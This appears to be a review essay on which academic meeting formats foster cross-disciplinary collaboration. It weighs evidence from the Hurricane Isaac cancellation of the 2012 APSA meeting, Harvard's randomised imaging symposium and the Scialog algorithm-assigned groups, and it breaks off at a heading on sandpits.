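# Which meeting formats lead to research collaboration across disciplines

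## What a meeting can change, and how its effect is measured

Academic meetings range from congresses with thousands of delegates to local weekly seminars. People attend them to present results, hear criticism, look for jobs and find collaborators. Funders and universities often pay for meetings in the hope that they will lead to collaboration, particularly between people trained in different fields or methods (cross-disciplinary work). *A scoping review about conference objectives and evaluative practices* (Neves, Lavis and Ranson, 2012) puts spending on large multi-day conferences at billions of dollars a year. Medicine alone has about 100,000 meetings a year, according to an estimate cited in *The Role of Conferences on the Pathway to Academic Impact* (de Leon and McQuillin, 2018).

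Researchers know much less about which kinds of meeting lead to collaboration. Collaboration here means joint research that leaves a record, such as a shared grant application or a co-authored paper. The question is difficult partly because very different events are called meetings, and partly because collaboration is rare and would sometimes have happened without the meeting.

### The formats

Neves and colleagues define a large conference as one that lasts more than one day and has at least 100 attendees. Organisers choose the speakers, and most conversation happens in the breaks. A small workshop gathers a few dozen people around one problem. *Funding for workshops* (2023), a call from EPSRC, the British public funder of engineering and physical sciences, limits workshops to about 60 people and excludes general conferences. A seminar series brings much the same audience back at regular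 intervals, usually for a single talk and questions.

At an unconference, the participants propose and choose the sessions, mostly on the spot. In *Ten Simple Rules for Organizing an Unconference*, Budd, Dinkel and colleagues (2015) say the aim is to favour conversation over presentation. They think the format suits small discussion groups best, though they mention one such event with 500 participants. A sandpit gives the organiser far more control. According to EPSRC's *Sandpits*, the funder selects 20 to 30 people, who must stay in residence together for the full five days while they form teams and compete for research money. The director and mentors, who cannot receive any of the money, recommend which projects to fund.

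A synthesis group is a small team from several fields that meets repeatedly to combine existing data or theory on one question. The first centre to host such groups, the National Center for Ecological Analysis and Synthesis (NCEAS) in California, dates from 1995, according to *Do synthesis centers synthesize?*. *Gender-Heterogeneous Working Groups Produce Higher Quality Science* reports that NCEAS groups have had between 4 and 40 members. Members keep their regular jobs and meet for short, intensive periods.

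A hub is a shared workplace or regular local venue used by researchers from several organisations, where much of the contact is unplanned. An online event can copy almost any of these formats, but people can easily attend without meeting anyone because virtual conferences almost always record their talks (*Ten Simple Rules for Attending Your First Conference*, 2021).

Real events mix these types. Scialog, a North American programme of three-day meetings with fewer than 70 participants each, is a small workshop by size. But an algorithm assigns people to discussion groups, and at the end participants form their own teams and compete for grants (Zajdela and Landry, 2026, *Higher-order interactions at scientific conferences influence team formation*). It is therefore hard to credit a good result from Scialog to any single feature.

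### Meeting, learning and working together

A meeting can have at least three kinds of result, and success at one says little about the others.

Contact is the easiest change for a meeting to produce. In *Building connections*, Génois, Zens and colleagues (2019) gave participants at two interdisciplinary conferences in Cologne badges that registered when two people stood face to face within about 1.5 metres. At one conference 79% of all possible pairs came into contact at least once, and at the other 51%. The crowded venues help to explain these high figures, and the badge data do not show whether two people discussed research or just stood together in a queue.

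An idea can also spread without a partnership, as when someone hears a talk, then reads the paper and cites it. De Leon and McQuillin track this outcome through downloads and citations, and describe two ways a conference could increase them. One is "advertisement", in which more people learn that the paper exists. The other is "maturation", in which the author improves the paper while preparing the talk or after hearing comments.

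Funders of cross-disciplinary meetings usually want joint research, which studies measure in different ways. A shared grant application appears within weeks, but the project may never get funding. A co-authored paper is firmer evidence but takes years. Génois and colleagues note that publication records also miss much joint work. The most informative studies measure more than one stage. For example, *Engineering serendipity* (Lane, Ganguli and colleagues, 2021) followed 15,817 pairs of scientists from a medical symposium, using badges to record their encounters and publication data to track what came later.

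### Why partners from other fields are hard to find

Economists describe the obstacle to turning contact into joint work as a search cost, which is the time and effort needed to find a suitable collaborator and judge the fit. *A Field Experiment on Search Costs and the Formation of Scientific Collaborations* (Boudreau, Brady and colleagues) lists what a scientist would want to know about a possible partner, little of which is on a staff web page: whether their skills complement the scientist's own, what they are currently interested in, whether they have time, equipment and staff, and whether the two would get on.

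People within a field pick up much of this information without looking for it, because they read the same journals and hear the same gossip. Someone looking outside their field may not know which specialty to search, what search terms to use, or how to tell good work from bad. For example, progress in medical imaging, the subject of the study by Boudreau and colleagues, needs people who understand the scanners and people who understand the diseases, and they typically have different training. Even after such people meet, they may use the same term for different things, which is presumably why EPSRC makes agreeing on a common language an explicit step of its sandpits.

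Researchers mostly work with others like themselves, from the same institution, a similar specialty or an existing circle of contacts. This is an example of what sociologists call homophily. Boudreau and colleagues raise three possible causes: people may prefer similar partners, coordinate with them more easily, or have less trouble finding them. Organisers need to distinguish between these causes because a well-designed meeting can make partners easier to find in an afternoon, but has much less effect on what people prefer or on how hard it is for a statistician and a surgeon to write a paper together.

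People don't always stick with others like themselves during coffee breaks. At the Cologne conferences the disciplines mixed rather well, and Génois and colleagues found only a slight tendency for people to keep to their own language or country. But both conferences were in computational social science, a field that already draws on several disciplines, so attendees were probably more willing than most to talk to people outside their own discipline.

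### Why attendance lists and satisfaction surveys mislead

A meeting's effect can't be measured just by counting how many participants later worked together, because some of them may have been working together already. *Static and Dynamic Aspects of Scientific Collaboration Networks* (Staudt, Schumm and colleagues, 2013) examined invitation-only computer science seminars at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German centre, and compared researchers who attended with those who were invited but did not come. Attendees published more with one another than absentees did after the seminars, but they had also done so before.

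A before-and-after comparison would have made the seminars look as if they reduced activity, because activity among both attendees and absentees rose until the seminar and fell slightly afterwards. Staudt and colleagues suspect that invitations tend to reach people at their busiest. Comparing attendees with absentees avoids this problem, and it showed no visible effect of the seminars. This is weak evidence that the seminars did nothing, because the study could match only 72% of invitees to publication records, and it measured averages and densities for whole groups, which one or two new partnerships would barely change.

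Time spent together is better evidence of a meeting's effect than attendance, but it has a similar flaw. *Catalyzing collaborations* (2021) reports that Scialog participants who became collaborators had spent 63% more effective time together than those who did not. The organisers had assigned the groups partly from a survey taken beforehand, so some of this difference may reflect their skill in predicting who would work well together. The study therefore also compared the actual schedule with alternatives the organisers could have chosen.

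Most evaluations do not get this far. Of the 44 papers that Neves and colleagues reviewed, ten aimed mainly to record general reactions, on forms that critics call "smile sheets", and only one used a control group. More recent work on medical conferences is similar. *Measuring continuing medical education conference impact and attendee experience* (Albrecht, Pratt and colleagues, 2024) covers 83 studies, of which 69 relied on surveys or interviews. Of the 74 that questioned attendees directly, only one used a fully validated questionnaire, and it concerned attitudes to a mobile app.

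Measuring a meeting's effect requires an estimate of the counterfactual, what the same people would have done without the meeting. Better questionnaires would not provide this, because a participant can truthfully say "I met my co-author there" without knowing whether the two would have met elsewhere the next year. Almost all respondents reported a positive experience of the online unconference described in *How to connect academics around the globe*, but their answers are weak evidence of whether new research followed. Counts of output have the same limitation. By 2007, 157 working groups at NCEAS had produced almost 2,000 publications, but we cannot tell from the total how many papers the same ecologists would have written had they stayed at home.

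### Three ways to estimate the missing comparison

Random assignment is one way to measure a meeting's effect. Suppose an organiser draws lots to seat 80 biologists and statisticians at ten tables, then checks whether pairs from the same table apply for grants together more often than pairs from different tables. Because the seating was random, the two sets of pairs should be alike on average in everything else, including how keen they were to collaborate. Boudreau and colleagues used this approach at Harvard, with rooms instead of tables.

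Researchers can rarely randomise who goes to a conference, so some look for a natural experiment, an outside event that changes who meets for reasons unrelated to the research. If a rail strike stopped participants from one city reaching a workshop, researchers could compare their later papers with those of participants who attended. De Leon and McQuillin found a real case in the hurricane that cancelled a large political science conference in 2012. Such an event is useful only if it doesn't affect people's research in other ways. If the strike also closed their laboratories for a month, the closure could explain any difference in their later papers.

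Difference-in-differences deals with changes that would have happened anyway. It takes the change in an affected group and subtracts the change in an unaffected one:

(affected after − affected before) − (unaffected after − unaffected before)

If yearly co-authorships fell from 50 to 40 among the regulars of a cancelled meeting but rose from 50 to 55 among the regulars of a similar meeting that went ahead, the estimated effect of the cancellation would be −10 − 5 = −15, or 15 fewer co-authorships a year. The method assumes that both groups would have followed the same trend without the cancellation. Researchers can't observe that directly, but they can check whether the groups followed the same trend in earlier years, as de Leon and McQuillin did for the papers at the two conferences they compared.

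Even random assignment leaves a problem when a study compares pairs of people. As a World Bank blog post on the Harvard experiment explains, whether one researcher teams up with a second may depend on whether a third, with a more attractive project, was in the same room. A higher rate of collaboration among same-room pairs could therefore partly reflect joint work that replaced work the same people would have done with others. Boudreau and colleagues think competition for partners played little part here, because collaborations were so rare and nobody faced a limit on how many they could form. That is plausible for grant applications, but would be less so for a project that takes two years.

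### The arithmetic of pairs

A meeting of n people contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so a meeting of 100 contains 4,950. To judge whether a meeting produced many collaborations, one also needs the base rate, the share of pairs that would have collaborated without it. In the Harvard study, 0.16% of the pairs who came on the same evening but sat in different rooms later applied for a grant together. For comparison, the chance that any two members of the medical school's faculty publish together in a given year is 0.06%.

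The meeting of 100 people has 4,950 possible pairs. At the 0.16% rate, about eight of those pairs would collaborate even if the meeting had no effect (4,950 × 0.0016). An organiser could therefore accurately report eight new partnerships even if the meeting caused none of them.

The Harvard figure does not apply well to other settings. At a conference of 3,000 people, it would imply more than 7,000 collaborations, or nearly five per participant. That is hard to believe, because the number of pairs grows roughly with the square of attendance while each researcher's working time stays the same. A meeting's rules also affect how many collaborations are counted. At the first Scialog meeting on energy storage, the data in Zajdela and Landry imply that about 4% of pairs joined the same proposal, some 25 times the Harvard figure, but the purpose of that event was to write team proposals. Raw counts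 are therefore a poor guide to which format works better.

Estimates are also imprecise because collaborations are rare. If a meeting of 100 people produced eight on average, and pairs formed independently, the count would fall between 3 and 14 in about 97 meetings out of 100. A format that raised the rate by half would produce 12 on average, which is within that range. To have an 80% chance of detecting that improvement at the usual 5% significance level, a trial would need roughly 50,000 pairs with the new format and as many without it, or about twenty meetings of 100 people in all. A real trial would need more because pairs are not independent. Each person belongs to 99 of them, and one unusually sociable participant can account for several collaborations.

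In the Harvard study, Boudreau and colleagues counted 19 collaborating pairs from the same room, eight more than the 11 they would have expected without any effect. They estimate an increase of 75%, with a 95% confidence interval from 4% to 112%, so the true effect could be anywhere from almost nothing to about a doubling.

### Four views of what works

With evidence this thin, people who run meetings disagree about how to run them. Some want researchers to meet as many others as possible, which favours large conferences. Others want the organiser to assign groups, because people left to themselves may stay with those they know. Advocates of unconferences reply that participants know best whom they need to talk to. A fourth group relies less on any single event and more on continued contact through seminars, working groups or a shared building.

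The choice among meeting formats depends largely on whether meetings work better for similar partners or different ones, whether the contact has to be in person or can happen by video, and whether the joint work that follows adds to research or displaces work that the same people would have done with someone else.

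## The case for large conferences

The argument for large conferences starts with the number of people who attend. A researcher at a meeting of 4,000 people has 3,999 possible partners within walking distance for several days, all on a single trip. A small workshop includes only the people its organisers thought to invite, which works if the organisers know who should meet whom. A large conference doesn't require that knowledge. Some researchers therefore treat conferences as markets for ideas, where a few days in the same place make searching easier for everyone, according to *Like stars* (Baruffaldi and Poege, 2024), a study of firms that take part in scientific conferences.

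The other half of the argument is that people at conferences sit through talks they did not come for, and some of those talks give them useful ideas. For *Temporary Colocation and Collaborative Discovery* (2019), Chai and Freeman interviewed 18 life scientists about what they got from conferences. A molecular biologist in the United Kingdom recalled having a theory but no confidence in it until a visitor from Harvard gave a talk on something completely different, which made a few experiments seem worthwhile. The biologist probably would not have found that talk through a literature search.

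A large conference makes all of this possible, but attendees can also spend the four days with old friends, and even someone who talks to 40 strangers has met only 1% of a crowd of 4,000. The best test of whether large conferences actually increase collaboration between researchers comes from the 2012 hurricane.

### The meeting that Hurricane Isaac cancelled

In August 2012, the American Political Science Association (APSA) cancelled its annual meeting in New Orleans at less than 48 hours' notice as Hurricane Isaac approached. The meeting usually brings together about 3,000 presenters from more than 700 institutions. The full programme was already public, and it listed 4,203 authors, chairs and discussants who were due to spend four days together.

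Campos, Leon and McQuillin (2018), in *Lost in the Storm*, followed what these people went on to write. For comparison they used the Midwest Political Science Association's annual meeting, the discipline's other very large conference, which has almost the same format. It takes place in April, so the August storm could not have affected who attended in 2012. The data cover the 2009 to 2012 editions of both meetings and include 17,467 academics and about 86 million pairs.

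The researchers counted a collaboration if two participants posted a joint working paper between one and three years after the meeting, or published a joint journal article in the third or fourth calendar year after it (2015 or 2016 for the cancelled meeting). They left out earlier publications because that work was probably well under way before the meeting. For the same reason, they left out pairs who were already presenting a paper together.

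Across all eight meetings, 15.6% of participants later co-authored something with another participant. The cancellation lowered that chance by 2.4 percentage points, or about 16%. This difference-in-differences estimate also compares each person with themselves after other meetings, so a few habitual collaborators cannot account for it. Its standard error implies a 95% confidence interval from 0.7 to 4.1 points, so the size of the effect is quite uncertain.

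The loss came to about 76 collaborations, or one for every 55 people in the programme. Times Higher Education's *Lost in the storm* gives 624 expected and 548 observed (the article calls them papers, but the study counted pairs of co-authors). The figure of 76 comes from simple averages. When Campos and colleagues added controls, they estimated about 7.4 fewer collaborations per million pairs, or roughly 65 for a meeting of this size, with a 95% interval from almost none to about 130. That range is probably too narrow, because the calculation assumes pairs are independent.

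These partnerships went missing from within the group, and participants' total published output did not measurably fall.

### Who lost partners, and where they would have met

Collaboration fell between institutions, mostly among people already working on related topics. The chance of co-authoring with a participant from a different institution fell by 17% to 25%, depending on the sample and controls. The chance of co-authoring with a participant from the same institution did not clearly change. This fits the search-cost explanation, because people in the same department can find each other without a conference.

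More surprisingly, Campos and colleagues detected no effect of the cancellation on co-authorship within sessions, or between presenters and their discussants when they looked at those pairs separately. The Harvard experiment, by contrast, found a large effect of sharing a room. A possible reason is that the Harvard rooms were for brainstorming, while a political science panel consists mainly of four talks and a discussant's comments.

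The null result is not very precise, though. Only 1.8% of participants later co-authored with someone from their own session, and the 95% interval for the cancellation's effect runs from a fall of 1.0 percentage point to a rise of 0.6. The result therefore does not rule out the possibility that the cancellation halved these partnerships.

If sessions did not produce the partnerships, they probably began in the corridors or at receptions and dinners. An epigeneticist in France told Chai and Freeman that what matters most is "what you hear in the halls and in the coffee breaks". The hurricane study can't confirm this because the storm cancelled both the panels and the coffee breaks, so their effects can't be separated.

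### How far to trust the hurricane result

The storm also cancelled a job market. Universities hold first interviews at the APSA meeting, so some young political scientists may have co-authored less because they ended up in a worse-fitting department or outside academia. Campos and colleagues found that the overall share of candidates who got academic posts that year matched the share in the years before and after, and that participants with no earlier publications were not clearly less likely to publish later. The job market is therefore unlikely to explain the whole effect, though some candidates may still have ended up in less suitable posts.

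A second difficulty is that the programme lists people who may never have planned to attend, because it names every co-author of a paper and only one had to register. The cancellation made no difference to people who would have stayed at home, so including them should make the effect look smaller than it was. Among the 69% of participants who were sole authors, chairs or discussants, and so almost certainly meant to come, the chance of a collaboration fell by about the same 2.4 points, from a slightly lower starting level. In this group, however, the fall in partnerships with new co-authors was no longer statistically significant. There is therefore stronger evidence that the conference helps people to collaborate than that it introduces them to new collaborators.

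In addition, 1,109 academics signed a petition to boycott the 2012 meeting because Louisiana did not recognise same-sex marriages. If the boycotters had been unusually collaborative and had gone to the Midwest meeting instead, they could have created a false effect. About half of the signatories appear in the data, but Campos and colleagues found no sign that they had moved to the Midwest meeting or differed from other participants.

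A larger problem is that the evidence comes from only one hurricane. The confidence interval reflects how much people differ from one another, but not how much the gap between the two conferences would have changed in an ordinary year. Three earlier editions of each conference give little basis for estimating that change. Participants' publication records and previous collaborations did follow similar trends at both meetings, which makes the comparison somewhat more credible.

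However, the study measured the effect of losing only one year's meeting. Many of the same people could meet at the Midwest conference the next April or at APSA the following summer. Abolishing large conferences might reduce collaboration by much more than 16%.

### Readers and citations

De Leon and McQuillin used the same cancellation to study the papers rather than the people. They compiled a list of 29,142 papers from the two conferences, 12,070 of them from APSA, and tracked downloads from the Social Science Research Network, an online archive of working papers. The cancellation reduced downloads by about five per paper, compared with an average of nine across all papers.

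The study tracked citations for all the APSA papers and a random sample of about a fifth of the Midwest papers. Four years later, 14.5% of the papers from the cancelled APSA meeting had been cited at least once. The estimates imply that holding the meeting would have raised that share by five to six percentage points, or about 40%.

This result is weaker than it looks. When de Leon and McQuillin kept only papers with closely matching authors, the effect on citations after two years was significant only if they also compared each author's papers across meetings. After four years, the conference had no clear effect on a paper's chance of reaching five citations. Conferences seem to help papers get noticed at all, but there is little sign that they make papers widely influential.

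The association posted a printed programme to every participant after the cancellation, so people could still look up the titles and write to the authors. They missed hearing the talks and getting comments on their own. Authors with few publications, or from outside the top ten institutions, lost the most. The citations they lost were not concentrated among conference participants, and papers from the cancelled meeting were less likely to be online two years later. Both facts suggest that these authors lost comments, or perhaps a push to finish the paper, more than publicity.

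Well-established authors instead lost citations from others in their own session. So a session may spread ideas among its participants even if, as the co-authorship data suggest, it does not lead them to work together.

### Ideas people came for and ideas they came across

The storm removed every part of the conference at once, so it can't be used to measure what a talk adds by itself. *Intentional and serendipitous diffusion of ideas* (Teplitskiy, Park and colleagues, 2022) used scheduling clashes to isolate the effect of talks. Its data come from Confer, an app used at 25 computer science conferences between 2013 and 2020. Users marked the papers that interested them and received a personal timetable. The analysis covers 2,481 users and 5,996 papers.

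Sometimes two papers that a user has marked are presented at the same time. The study assumes that the user then has a one-in-two chance of seeing each, or one in three if three clash, and so on. It then tests whether users were more likely to cite a paper within two years if they had been free to see it presented. The model adjusts for differences between papers and between users, so it in effect compares one person who could go to a talk with another, equally interested, who had a clash. All the papers were finished and available online, so neither access to them nor comments from the audience can explain a difference.

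Users cited 2.4% of the papers they had marked if they had no chance of seeing the talk, and 3.9% if they were free to go. For unmarked papers in the same session as a marked paper, the rate rose from 0.4% to 0.9%. That gain is small in absolute terms, but there were so many of these papers that, by a rough calculation, they account for 30.5% of all the extra citations that talks produced. Teplitskiy and colleagues consider this estimate conservative because it leaves out every other kind of chance discovery, such as a conversation in a queue.

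However, users may have edited their timetables. Someone who badly wanted to see a talk might have deleted whatever clashed with it, so the papers without clashes would be the ones people cared about most. If this explained the result, dropping all the papers without clashes should have shrunk the effect. Instead, the effect grew from 1.5 to 4.3 points for marked papers and from 0.5 to 1.8 points for the others. This is evidence against the editing explanation, but the size of the effect is uncertain because the estimate roughly tripled when half the data were removed.

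The least encouraging finding for anyone who wants to connect different fields is that people mostly discovered work near their own that they had missed. Teplitskiy and colleagues used a language model's numerical summary of titles and abstracts to measure how close each paper was to the user's earlier work. Among the closest quarter of papers, being free to attend added 2.7 points for marked papers and 1.9 for unmarked ones. In the more distant half, the effects were small and not statistically significant at the 5% level.

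Users may have skipped the more distant talks, or heard them and found nothing to use. To try to separate these explanations, the study compared sessions that should have been equally attractive to a user. Distant papers still received fewer citations, which points to the second explanation. But even the most distant papers were on the programme of the same computer science conference, and most of the data come from two conferences on how people use computers. The result may not apply to disciplines as far apart as economics and biology.

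### The Gordon Research Conferences

Outside political science and computing, the main evidence comes from the Gordon Research Conferences, a long-running series in the natural sciences. Each one gathers 80 to 150 people for a week at a remote site, with no parallel sessions and with afternoons set aside for informal activities. Some just pass the usual threshold of 100 people for a large conference, but they are much closer to a workshop than to APSA.

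Chai and Freeman identified 1,254 attendees from the attendance lists of 15 such meetings in biology, held between 1992 and 1995. They matched each attendee with one or two researchers who had not attended but had similar research topics, experience, output, collaborations and citations. Then they compared how often members of each group published with the conference's attendees in the five years before and after it.

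Going to the conference raised collaboration with other attendees by 9.4% among people who had never worked with one, and by 19.5% among those who already had a co-author there. But across all attendees there was no significant change (the estimate is a fall of 1.8%). The two increases are hard to reconcile with the overall result, although the calculations differ. The 9.4% figure compares the groups only after the conference, because nobody in this subset had collaborated with an attendee before it.

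The comparison group is also weaker than the one the hurricane provided. Gordon attendees had to apply, and a biologist who applies to spend a week with 100 specialists may already be looking for collaborators. Matching on past publications does not account for that. Chai and Freeman therefore replaced actual attendance with a prediction based on how far away the person lived, their career stage and how typical their research profile was of the conference. This changed the results greatly, since the estimated increase for people with no earlier ties was more than tenfold without the adjustment.

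The adjustment works only if these three characteristics affect collaboration solely by changing who attends, which is doubtful. Junior researchers may look for new partners more actively whether or not they attend. Six of the 15 meetings took place in one New Hampshire town, so people who lived near the venue also tended to live near one another, which could itself lead them to collaborate.

Chai and Freeman acknowledge that they may not have eliminated selection bias. They had hoped to compare accepted applicants who attended with those who did not, but the organisers' privacy concerns prevented this. The Dagstuhl study made nearly the same comparison among invited researchers and found no visible effect. The Gordon results suggest only that week-long meetings might help, and the size of any effect is unknown.

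### Whether a conference needs to be large

None of these studies compares one large conference with several small ones. The hurricane study compares a large conference with no conference, which is much easier to improve on than several small ones. Short encounters can spread ideas in far smaller groups, too. *The Effect of Temporary Colocation on Knowledge Flows* finds that scientists who sat together on grant-review panels at the US National Institutes of Health cited each other more for up to ten years.

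Suppose the 4,200 political scientists had gone to 42 separate meetings of 100 people. Those meetings would contain about 208,000 pairs of people, compared with 8.8 million at the single large one. To produce 76 extra collaborations, they would need to create one for about every 2,700 pairs, raising the collaboration rate by about 0.037 percentage points. At Harvard, sharing a room for 90 minutes raised the rate by about 0.12 points, three times as much.

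The comparison favors small meetings, because the Harvard study counted grant applications rather than papers, and its participants worked within one institution and had come to hear about a grant. Still, it suggests that having millions of possible pairs is less of an advantage than it sounds, because most pairs will never talk.

Large conferences should most help researchers who need a rare kind of partner and cannot describe that person well enough for an organiser to find them. If the attendees were split into 42 groups, such a researcher would have about a 2% chance of being in the same group as that partner. Size helps only if such a partner attends, however. The APSA meeting has 52 main themes, but nearly everyone there is a political scientist, so a researcher who needs a neuroscientist could attend every year without meeting one.

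## The case for organisers deciding who meets whom

An organiser can invite a neuroscientist whom political scientists would never meet at their own conferences. Some organisers go further and hold assigned sessions, discussions whose members they choose. They argue that people do not find their best partners on their own, and that planning the conversations makes the search easier for everyone.

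Participants need a lot of time to find collaborators on their own. If 60 people each wanted five minutes alone with every other participant, they would need 59 rounds, or almost five hours. Five minutes is also too short to find out whether someone has the right skills and the time to use them. In practice, people talk to a handful of others and never learn whom they missed. An organiser who has read all 60 application forms can rule out most pairings before anyone arrives.

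People also tend to go back to partners they already have. Among the pairs who came on the same evening in the Harvard study, 40 had published together before, and six of them (15%) went on to apply for a grant together. The rate among the other pairs was 0.17%. An old partner may well be the best one, so this does not prove that researchers choose badly. But if researchers already knew who their best partners were, putting them in the same room at random should make no difference, and the Harvard study tested whether it does.

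### The Harvard experiment

In November 2011, Harvard invited all its life science researchers, including those at its affiliated hospitals, to compete for up to $800,000 to develop clinical uses of advanced medical imaging. It offered 15 grants of $50,000 each, plus a few prizes of $2,000 for early ideas. Every application needed at least two people, at least one of whom had attended an evening symposium. Boudreau and colleagues worked with the medical school to turn that symposium into an experiment.

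Applicants sent in a short statement about a medical problem that imaging might help to solve. The organisers received 471 statements and invited 435 of the applicants, as well as several imaging experts. Of the 402 people who took part, 42% described themselves mainly as imagers and the rest mainly as clinicians.

The symposium ran on three consecutive nights, with four rooms each night. A random draw assigned each participant to a night they had not ruled out and to a room of 28 to 43 people. After a 30-minute introduction, they spent 90 minutes in their rooms, with a 15-minute break halfway through when everyone could mingle.

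The organisers printed a poster for each participant in a standard format. It gave the participant's research question, why it mattered and what the project needed to succeed, each in no more than 300 characters. For the first 45 minutes, half the people stood by their posters while the other half walked around. Then they swapped. The organisers also used the draw to decide where in the room each poster stood.

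Afterwards, every participant received a booklet with the posters and contact details of everyone from all three nights. Anyone could look up anyone else, but people from the same room had had more chance to talk. Applications were due about five weeks later. The organisers told participants that reviewers would not know who was on each team, so that nobody would think they should team up with people from their own room.

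The arrangement created less contact than one might expect. About 17% of same-room pairs spent at least a minute face to face, compared with about 5% of pairs who came on the same night but sat in different rooms. These figures are calculated from the averages and correlations that Lane and colleagues report for the badges participants wore. The badges only registered people who faced each other within about a metre, so the true shares may be higher.

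### What sharing a room changed

| | Pairs | Pairs who applied together | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same room | 6,702 | 19 | 0.28% |
| Same night, different rooms | 19,962 | 33 | 0.16% |

The difference is about eight extra pairs, an increase of 75%. The 95% confidence interval that Boudreau and colleagues give, from 4% to 112%, may be too narrow. The simplest version of their estimate is significant only at the 10% level, so a matching 95% interval would include zero. Using the paper's rounded standard error, that interval would run from about −11% to 161%. Sharing a room probably helped, but the experiment was too small to show by how much.

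Sharing a room led about 12 more pairs in every hundred to talk, as measured by the badges, and about 0.12 more in every hundred to apply together. If conversation explains the whole effect on applications, roughly 100 more pairs had to talk to produce one extra joint application.

People at neighbouring posters were not significantly more likely to apply together than others in the same room. Neighbours had the easiest chance to talk, but this result is only weak evidence against the idea that conversation matters, because the study had few neighbouring pairs. The posters stood around the edge of each room, which produced only about 400 such pairs in the experiment. If neighbours had applied together at the same rate as others in the room, about one of these pairs would have done so. Even if standing side by side had tripled that rate, the study would probably have missed it. Boudreau and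 colleagues also found no significant effect of the number of people in the room, or of attending on the same night.

Each participant spent two and a quarter hours at the symposium, about 900 hours in total, or 110 hours for each of the eight extra pairs. The evening had other purposes, such as teaching clinicians about imaging, so it would be unfair to count all of that time as matchmaking. Boudreau and colleagues decline to say whether such events are worth the time they take. They found no sign that reviewers scored applications from same-room pairs differently from the others.

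A second limitation, which matters more for the argument about assigned groups, is that the organisers drew the rooms by lot, so the experiment didn't test whether an organiser can pick good partners. It shows that an arranged conversation can help even when nobody has thought about who should have it. The experiment also didn't include an evening of free mingling, so we can't tell whether assigned rooms work better. The increase came mainly from pairs in the same clinical area, which is discouraging for anyone who wants to connect distant fields.

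### Groups chosen by algorithm

The Scialog meetings come closer to a test of an organiser's choices. Research Corporation for Science Advancement, an American non-profit funder, runs them, each on one broad topic such as energy storage or the chemistry of the cell. About 50 early-career scientists attend each meeting, and about ten senior scientists lead discussions.

Before the meeting, participants fill in a survey that includes questions about how well they know each other. An algorithm then searches for groups that mix disciplines, research methods and genders, with as few existing professional ties as possible. It also avoids grouping anyone with the same kind of people twice. Participants meet in groups of about ten for 75-minute sessions and in groups of three or four for half-hour sessions.

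When organisers decide who meets whom, participants meet far more of the others than they probably would on their own. According to figures in Zajdela and Landry, the average participant at the 2015 astrophysics meeting shared at least one session with 46 or 47 of the 48 others. At a 64-person molecular biology meeting, the figure was 40 of the 63 others.

The organisers assign the conversations but not the teams. On the last day, teams of two to four people write short proposals. The rules bar some pairs who have worked together before from joining the same team. The funder then gives between 17% and 33% of the proposals a small grant for early work.

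*Catalyzing collaborations*, the earlier study of these meetings, tested whether the groups affected who teamed up by comparing one meeting's real schedule with alternatives that the algorithm had rated about equally good. The researchers combined each of the best 50 alternatives for the larger groups with each of the best 50 for the smaller ones, which gave 2,500 schedules that the organisers could have used. If the groups had no effect, the eventual teammates should have had about as much time together under these schedules as they did in reality. They would have had less under more than 99% of them. The only exceptions kept the real small groups and changed just the larger ones, so the small groups probably mattered most.

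*Catalyzing collaborations* found that half an hour together in a small group raised the odds of two strangers joining the same proposal nearly ninefold. Among 984 pairs who did not know each other beforehand, those who had shared a group had odds of about 0.15. The odds were about 0.017 for pairs who had not shared a group but would have under one of the alternative schedules.

This is good evidence, though weaker than evidence from random assignment. The organisers used their own criteria to choose the final schedule from those that were nearly equal. If they picked it because some of the groups looked promising, the measured effect of being grouped together would include the effect of the organisers' judgement.

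The effect was probably so much larger than at Harvard for two reasons. One is that a group of four leaves nobody out, while most people in a Harvard room never spoke to each other. The other is that Scialog participants had to find partners at the meeting. Harvard applicants had five weeks and could team up with anyone, and 148 of their 224 applications included only one symposium attendee.

The second reason is that people might have joined different teams under a different schedule, since someone who has to join a team by Sunday will naturally turn to the people they have just talked to. Those who joined any proposal joined only about one and a half on average, so a new partnership probably often replaced another. The ninefold figure therefore shows that the schedule influenced who worked with whom, but not that it increased the number of teams.

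Assigned groups also seem to help less when people already know each other. Participants at the astrophysics meeting knew each other much better beforehand than those at the other three meetings in the study. There, the time pairs spent together was a weaker predictor of who teamed up, and how well they already knew each other was a stronger predictor. Across the meetings, neither measure predicted which proposals won funding. As at Harvard, the evidence suggests that organisers can change who applies together, but it doesn't show that the resulting proposals are better.

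### Teams of three

Most of this research counts pairs, although many research teams are larger. In March 2026, Zajdela and Landry published an analysis of teams of three at the first meeting in each of four Scialog series. The participants could have formed about 113,900 trios, and 52 of these, or about one in 2,200, became teams.

The analysis measures contact in scaled minutes, the length of a session divided by the number of people in it. A 30-minute session with three people counts as ten scaled minutes, and so does a 90-minute session with nine. This assumes everyone speaks for the same amount of time, which is rarely true but a reasonable starting point.

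Zajdela and Landry distinguish four ways three people might have met before forming a team. The last column shows how much ten extra scaled minutes of each kind of meeting multiplied the odds of a team forming in their model. They report the first and last figures, and the other two follow from their coefficients.

| Contact among the three | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|
| All three were in the same session | 22 |
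| Each pair met, but never all three together | 13 |
| One person met both of the others, who did not meet each other | 7 |
| Only two of them met | 2.4 |

The arrangement in the second row takes more organising than it seems to, because each of the three pairs needs its own ten scaled minutes. One joint session is easier to arrange and is more strongly linked with teams. An organiser who wants a team of three might therefore do better to seat all three together than to introduce them two at a time.

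The model itself is a logistic regression, a standard method for estimating the probability of a yes-or-no outcome:

log(p / (1 − p)) = −9.9 + 0.31a + 0.26b + 0.19c + 0.086d

Here p is the probability that the three form a team, and a, b, c and d are the scaled minutes of each kind of contact, in the order of the table. If no two of the three ever shared a session, all four are zero and p is about 0.005%, or one in 20,000.

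If the organiser puts these three people in a group of their own for 30 minutes, a equals 10 and the right-hand side becomes −9.9 + 3.1 = −6.8. The probability rises to about 0.11%, or one in 900. The odds are 22 times higher, but they started so low that a team is still very unlikely. If the three also share a 75-minute session with seven other people, that adds 7.5 scaled minutes, and the probability rises to about 1.1%.

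Zajdela and Landry acknowledge that these figures are predictions, not causal effects. The algorithm grouped people partly by their characteristics and survey answers, so trios who spent a lot of time together may have differed from other trios in ways that also affected whether they teamed up. The bias could go in either direction. For example, the algorithm tends to separate people who know each other, and such people were clearly more likely to collaborate at two of the four meetings in the earlier study.

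The results are also less precise than they look, because the model treats the trios as independent even though each participant belongs to more than a thousand of them. The earlier test with alternative schedules makes it plausible that time in small groups leads people to form teams, but nobody has repeated that test for trios.

### Sandpits and ideas labs

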